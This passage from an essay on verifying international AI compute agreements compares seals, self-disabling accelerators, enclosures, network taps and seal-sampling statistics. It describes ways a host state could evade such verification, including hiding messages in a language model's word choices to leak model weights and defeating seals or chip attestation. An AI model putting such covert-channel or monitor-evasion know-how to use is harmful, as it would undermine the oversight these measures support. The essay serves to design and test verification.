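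The reports aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks very unlikely for anything built into the accelerator, since Petrie and Aarne expected such designs to need between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older hardware at the frontier. An enclosure that fits around existing machines could come sooner. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts on-chip metering, which includes FlexHEG, in the third of four readiness classes, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

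### Should the accelerator disable itself?

Petrie and colleagues set the most demanding goal, a device that withstands tampering even by states. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to be less secure. In the more cautious companion report, Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, and propose starting with tamper evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also lists protection against attackers with a state's resources as an open problem.

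Ansari would follow the IAEA in making tamper evidence the goal rather than the first step. Governments have a point of control today because few companies can make advanced chips, but the strongest mechanisms may not be ready before more manufacturers appear. Partly for this reason, Ansari considers a good seal available soon more useful than a perfect enclosure that arrives too late.

Baker and colleagues raise different objections, and better engineering would answer only some of them. A chip or server that refuses forbidden work gives somebody the power to switch off another country's computers. Requiring several parties to approve any such decision reduces the danger, as would a licence system that lets the inspectorate see each licence but not refuse it. A self-disabling mechanism also constrains only the accelerators that have it. Somebody would still have to find older machines without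 it, and factories making chips without it, through the inspections and intelligence that the mechanism was supposed to make less necessary.

Baker and colleagues are wary of using one chip both to run AI and to monitor it, because manufacturers compete on speed and a flaw in the silicon usually can't be repaired after production. Replacing four million H100s because of such a flaw would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. They therefore describe a combination of features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers, each making up for weaknesses in the others. The monitoring devices would sit beside the accelerators in tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors sample at random, or ideally in tamper-proof ones. A monitor gives off little heat and does not stop the accelerator when it breaks, so it is much easier to enclose than an accelerator.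 However, it has to infer from outside what the chip is doing, and a host could feed it false signals, so its estimates will have wider margins of error.

All three groups would initially accept tamper evidence for checking past conduct. They disagree about whether it is enough when a host breaks out openly, as North Korea did at Yongbyon. Tamper evidence only warns other governments, which may be enough if the host still has to train a model. Meta's Llama 3 run lasted at least 54 days, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days. A host that already has a trained model could start using its accelerators for forbidden purposes the same day.

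Self-disabling enclosures would delay a host by the time needed to get past each one. Suppose a host wants 10,000 of the 100,000 accelerators and has 100 expert teams, each of which needs two days per enclosure. The table shows how enclosure size would affect this delay and the frequency of repairs at the 2 percent fault rate.

| | One accelerator | Chassis of 8 | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures in the data centre | 100,000 | 12,500 | About 1,400 |
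| Chance that one needs no repair in a year | 98 percent | 85 percent | 23 percent |
| Time to free 10,000 accelerators | 200 days | 25 days | Under 3 days |

The smallest enclosure does best on both counts, but it is the hardest to cool and needs the most encryption. If half the attempts destroyed the hardware, the host would need twice as long. If the teams learned to open an enclosure in two hours, or found a software flaw that let them avoid opening it, most of the delay would disappear. The two-day figure is an assumption. Petrie and Aarne say that the cost of defeating each additional enclosure is difficult to estimate. Until specialists have attacked real enclosures, nobody can say whether self-disabling hardware would give other governments months or only a few hours.

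## Sealing servers, racks and monitoring devices in an inspected data centre

An inspectorate that had to start work next year would have to begin before specialists finished testing self-disabling enclosures by attacking them. It would have cap seals, fibre loops, cameras and metal boxes, and would have to decide what to secure with them, from a single accelerator board to the whole building. Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may want enclosures of several sizes at once. A cheaper option is to leave the servers unsealed and protect only the instruments that monitor them.

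### How much hardware one repair exposes

Seal placement doesn't affect the number of repairs, but it determines how much healthy hardware a technician can reach while a seal is off. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators, a 2 percent fault rate leads to about 2,000 openings a year whether the seals are on boards, chassis or racks. Removing a board seal exposes only the faulty board, but removing a rack seal also exposes 71 other accelerators and the cables between them.

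The 2 percent repair rate may be too low. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours from the Llama 3 run mentioned earlier, almost nine times that rate. Restarts probably clear many of these failures, so the true repair rate should lie between the two figures. The table shows how often a repair would open each seal at either rate.

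| What the seal closes | Seals needed | Accelerators behind each | Time between repairs at 2 percent a year | Time between repairs at one per 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 100,000 | 1 | 50 years | 6 years |
| Chassis | 12,500 | 8 | 6 years | 9 months |
| Rack | About 1,400 | 72 | 8 months | 29 days |
| Enclosure of eight racks | About 170 | 576 | 1 month | 3 to 4 days |
| Whole site | A few per door | 100,000 | 4 hours | 30 minutes |
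| Inspector's own devices | About 170, at one per eight racks | None | Unaffected | Unaffected |

A seal on a board's cover would reveal that someone had opened or swapped that accelerator. It would not detect changes to the rest of the chassis, so a host could add a second network card beside eight boards with intact seals. One round of 100,000 checks would also be almost four times the number the IAEA does worldwide in a year.

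A seal on the chassis lid also protects the network card, the management controller and the disks. Disks matter because some verification schemes include memory wipes, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data to overwrite anything forbidden, and a hidden disk would let the host keep a copy. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, gives undeclared disks as an example of what inspectors could find by opening a server. However, a lid seal does not stop anyone from plugging a cable into the back of the machine, so every unused socket would need its own sealed cover.

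A rack seal solves the problem of the sockets if the doors enclose them, but a fibre loop through the doors would not reveal a cut in the side panel. At the higher failure rate, a technician would open each rack about once a month, which is as often as inspectors might visit.

### Pods, containers and buildings

Harack and colleagues give particular attention to the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together on one task. Many of the rules states might agree on apply to training a model or answering users' requests, which usually takes a pod rather than one chip. A gateway machine at the edge of the pod could record what goes in and out. A gap of a few feet around the pod would make it harder to hide other connections.

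If a chip in a pod dies, the operator could prove that it is off and leave it in place. Operators will often want to replace it quickly, but Harack and colleagues think this puts verification at risk unless an inspector oversees the work. They call for a study of what such supervision would cost. In the example, at the rate of 2 percent a year, one inspector on the day shift could attend all five or six daily repairs. At the higher rate there would be 48 repairs a day, and if each took an hour, two inspectors would have to be on duty around the clock. Filling those two posts would take about ten people, whose wages would be tiny compared with the $3.75 billion that the servers are worth at the price assumed earlier. A host may object more to having foreign inspectors permanently beside its machines than to the cost.

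MIRI describes a box for eight of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, with thin sheet-metal walls, doors for maintenance, and bent ducts for cables, water and air. The box is meant to keep the host from communicating with its own machines by radio or some other hidden route. Inspectors can tolerate some leakage, because sending out a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take over three years. They would still have to examine the walls, since an optical fibre thinner than a millimetre can carry far more than 5 kilobits a second through a small hole.

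The survey's simplest tamper indicator is a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if someone drills up through the floor. An inspector can hardly mistake a shattered plate for wear, and a host would struggle to replace it without moving the rack. MIRI estimates that parts for the whole defence, including power filters and radio jammers, would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or at most about 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. The estimate assumes mass production and excludes guards and inspections. It comes from a three-week study, and MIRI found the price of power filters hard to estimate.

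A shipping container could hold one or more pods whose location the host wants to keep secret, such as an army's. Both sides would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and close the container, and the host could then take it anywhere. Sensors inside would report continuously through the host's network. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring the container back. Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative and warn that an adversary could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's location from the time its sensors registered the event. The host would also have to either leave faults unrepaired or return the container for a new inspection. At the higher failure rate, a container with a single pod of 72 accelerators would lose about one accelerator a month, so the host would have to pack spares.

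Door seals are of little use on a whole data centre because people go in and out all day. Inspectors would first check intensively that the hardware and wiring matched the declaration, then rely on cameras and other sensors at the entrances. They would return for repairs, upgrades, random checks and any challenge inspection a state demanded. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites with restricted physical access, which makes them unsuitable for general use. These sites are meant to protect the owner's models from foreign spies, but their restrictions would not reassure a foreign inspector because the owner controls access.

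### Watching the cables instead of the chips

Some researchers want to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Their main tool is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, all traffic in and out of the data centre passes through a gateway, which computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectorate. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The host keeps the data, and the inspectorate later picks some hashes at random. The host must then supply the matching data to a closed facility for an automatic check, and fails if it cannot.

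The gateway also protects the host from the inspectorate. An optical splitter, a simple piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the host a copy of everything sent to the inspectorate. The host recomputes the hashes and can check whether anything else is being sent with them.

Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a larger system built around such taps. The closed facility is inside the host's data centre and contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the host's computation from the supplied data, and the result leaves the room only if all the clusters agree. Operators could add the system to existing servers, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent.

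Both designs depend on data leaving only through the taps, and Cankaya and colleagues say they do not address the physical monitoring this requires. A technician could carry a disk out of the building, so sealing the disk bays and unused sockets would be useful even if no one sealed the accelerators.

Seals can't stop information from leaving inside legitimate traffic. A language model often has several acceptable next words, and a host can hide a message in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 accelerators serving users at full speed could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, even if inspectors rerun the computations approximately. At that rate, a host could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days without breaking a seal or tampering with the network tap. They prefer to make the computations exactly repeatable, so that the host can't choose between words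 to hide a message.

### What each design needs from seals

Cankaya's system never relies on seals alone to protect against tampering. Cameras, sensors or guards continuously record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and inspectors check any seals by random sampling. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee detecting tampering by a capable state whose methods are unknown.

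A weak seal adds little if cameras already cover everything. Suppose the cameras miss 10 percent of intrusions and inspectors checking the seal afterwards independently miss 80 percent. Together they would miss 8 percent, only slightly fewer than the cameras alone. A seal check that missed only 20 percent would reduce the combined figure to 2 percent. Seals are more valuable when they and the cameras fail for different reasons, for instance when a power cut stops the recording but doesn't affect a metal cap seal.

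MIRI wants the verifier's own parts to show signs of tampering. Their electronics could sit in clear resin mixed with reflective particles, as in the body of the COBRA V seal, and the inspectorate would record the particles' positions. This method reveals only tampering that happens after the inspectorate makes its record, so it can't detect that a part was altered in the factory.

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes linking attestation by the chips with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. Unlike the tap designs, this requires the inspectorate to trust the chips' signatures, which the TEE.fail attack showed to be vulnerable to someone with physical access. The cameras would have to show that nobody had such access. A seal on the chassis would help, because a camera can show a technician working at a rack but might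 miss a small device left inside a server. Aarne doesn't discuss seals. According to Aarne, much of the technology exists but lacks the standards on which states could base an agreement.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and its categories also don't include seals. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras. The comparison groups similar measures together, so some proposals may mention seals in their details. But designers who expect continuous monitoring evidently see seals as a supporting measure.

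Seals are easiest to use on the inspectorate's own devices. The example data centre has about 170 taps, one for each unit of eight racks, and inspectors could check all of them each month. Server repairs would not disturb them. If a seal looked wrong, the inspector could replace the tap on the spot and take the original away for examination without stopping any of the host's work.

### How many seals to check

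Inspectors could not check 100,000 board seals on every visit, so they would choose a random sample. Let N be the number of sealed units, k the number the host has tampered with, and d the chance that a check recognises a defeated seal. A randomly chosen unit is one of the tampered ones with probability k/N, so a single check exposes the host with probability d·k/N. If the inspectors make n independent checks, the chance that at least one exposes the host is

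P = 1 − (1 − d·k/N)^n

Suppose the host has tampered with 1,000 of the 100,000 boards. If inspectors recognise every defeated seal they check (d = 1), 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, as in the earlier chassis example. If they recognise only one in five (d = 0.2), the chance falls to 45 percent, and they would need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95 percent. Both values of d are illustrative.

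More checks also produce more false alarms. One of the 83 Pucks that Sandia assembled turned black by itself. At that rate, 1,500 checks would give about 18 false alarms, alongside only 3 real finds. Inspectors would have 21 suspicious seals, but an honest host would have at least that many in over a quarter of such rounds by chance. The total is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone cheated, so inspectors have to establish what happened to each seal.

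Smaller violations are much harder to find. A table in Cankaya's draft shows that if the host needed only 100 accelerators, inspectors would have to make 3,000 checks even with d = 1. With d = 0.2, they would need about 15,000 checks and would get about 180 false alarms.

Sealing racks instead of boards reduces both the total number of seals, N, and the number the host must defeat, k. The host could get its 1,000 accelerators from 14 racks. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of detecting a defeated seal when they check it (d = 0.2), checking all 1,400 rack seals gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of those 14. Inspectors do about as much checking as with boards but apply far fewer seals. With enclosures of eight racks, the host would need to open only two, and checking every enclosure would give a 36 percent chance of catching it. Large enclosures need fewer seals, but each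 seal has to be much better or be examined much more closely.

The formula assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the attack, which may be too optimistic. As Cankaya points out, a host can practise in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the methods that work. If a counterfeit seal passes the inspector's seal reader once, it will probably pass every time. Suppose d = 0.2 means that there is a one in five chance that the inspection method can expose the host's chosen attack. Then the chance of catching the host cannot exceed 20 percent, however many seals the inspectors check.

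Inspectors should therefore vary their methods and take some seals to a laboratory. If the laboratory recognised every defeated seal, examining 50 would give a nearly 40 percent chance of detection, the same as 250 on-site checks with d = 0.2. Laboratory examination would also catch attacks that are invisible on site.

The most thorough examination is to dismantle the hardware. MIRI estimates that examining ten racks this way would disassemble or destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. If the host had altered 1 percent of its racks, there would be less than a 10 percent chance that the ten included an altered one. Dismantling makes more sense if the host has ordered every rack with the same hidden component, because inspectors would then need to dismantle only one.

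### Who puts the seals on

Under the IAEA's rule, an operator may apply or remove a seal, but not both, so most repairs would require an inspector. Between rival states, the host also has reason to distrust the seals. Harack and colleagues say that most tamper-evident measures would have no effect on the host's security. This is true of a metal cap, but less obviously true of a rival's electronic seal with a radio, attached to a rack that holds secret models.

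Cankaya argues that a state should never fully trust a chip it did not make, even after inspecting it. By that rule, the host would distrust an active seal from the verifier, and the verifier would distrust one from the host. Passive seals avoid this problem because they contain no chips and both states can take samples apart, but these seals keep no log. An inspectorate might use passive seals on the host's servers and active seals only on devices outside the rooms that hold secrets.

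The host might alter a tap to hide traffic, and the verifier might alter it to steal data. Each state could put its own passive seal on the same lid, so that neither could open the tap without breaking the other's seal. This would extend Cankaya's approach from computers to seals. In that approach, each state relies on its own machine and both compare the results.

Inspectors may be spies or take bribes. Cankaya suggests that a host could require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. MIRI suggests unannounced visits by teams drawn from several organisations. Such teams would make it harder for a single corrupt inspector to report a broken seal as intact, or for a hostile one to leave something behind in a rack.

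### When a seal is ambiguous

A damaged seal may mean an attack, a careless technician or a faulty batch. Cankaya discusses the same difficulty with failed data checks, which can result from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. As with the darkened Pucks, excusing every failure would protect cheats, and punishing every one would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to show the danger of escalating on ambiguous evidence.

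One partial remedy is to test the system before anyone depends on it, so that both sides know how often seals fail without tampering and what those failures look like. Cankaya also wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, ending with a finding of either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. In the draft, Cankaya does not work out the steps and asks arms control specialists for advice.

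If a server's seal were damaged, the parties might begin by photographing it together and comparing the damage with the repair record and the camera footage. If that did not explain the damage, they would disconnect the server and examine it. Neither side would accept an examination by the other alone, because whoever had the server could alter it and blame the other side. Harack and colleagues propose a facility for such cases that both states have inspected, where their engineers work side by side. In the example with 1,500 checks, the parties would have to resolve 21 cases. At the price assumed earlier, removing all 21 boards for a month would take about $800,000 of hardware out of use, which a site with spares could afford.

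Some cases will remain unresolved. The parties could agree on a limit for them, as Cankaya recommends for faults in the computers that do the checking. If they tolerated up to 26 suspicious seals in 1,500 checks, an honest host would exceed the limit in about 3 percent of rounds, and the host that had tampered with 1,000 boards would exceed it in only about 12 percent. A limit is therefore a poor substitute for investigating each suspicious seal, and a cheating host would also know how many failures the inspectors would tolerate. Inspectors would learn more by looking for patterns, such as false alarms that cluster in one room or around one technician's shifts.

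The host also needs a reason to cooperate. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which the finished model leaves the data centre locked with two keys, one held by each side. If the checks gave inconsistent results, the verifier could withhold its key until the host explained them. The parties could treat an unexplained problem with a seal the same way. The host would then want to resolve the problem quickly, because it could not use a model that was expensive to train. But a verifier could invent doubts about a seal to delay a rival's model, so a third party might have to decide when an explanation was good enough.

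### Tests on real servers

None of these proposals reports a test of a safeguards seal on an AI server. MIRI only surveyed published research. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their gateway in software, at about 39 megabits a second, and say the design still needs testing on real equipment. The Sandia and Los Alamos tests described earlier examined the seals themselves, but not on working servers, where they would be exposed to hot air, vibration and frequent repairs.

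A first trial could be small. Cankaya and colleagues think that one AI server, a gateway and a second server for checking would be enough to demonstrate their device. Researchers could put seals on the same equipment, let technicians repair it for several months, and have a separate team secretly defeat some of the seals. Inspectors who did not know which seals had been defeated would then check them, and their results would provide estimates of d and the false-alarm rate, which the sampling calculation had to assume.
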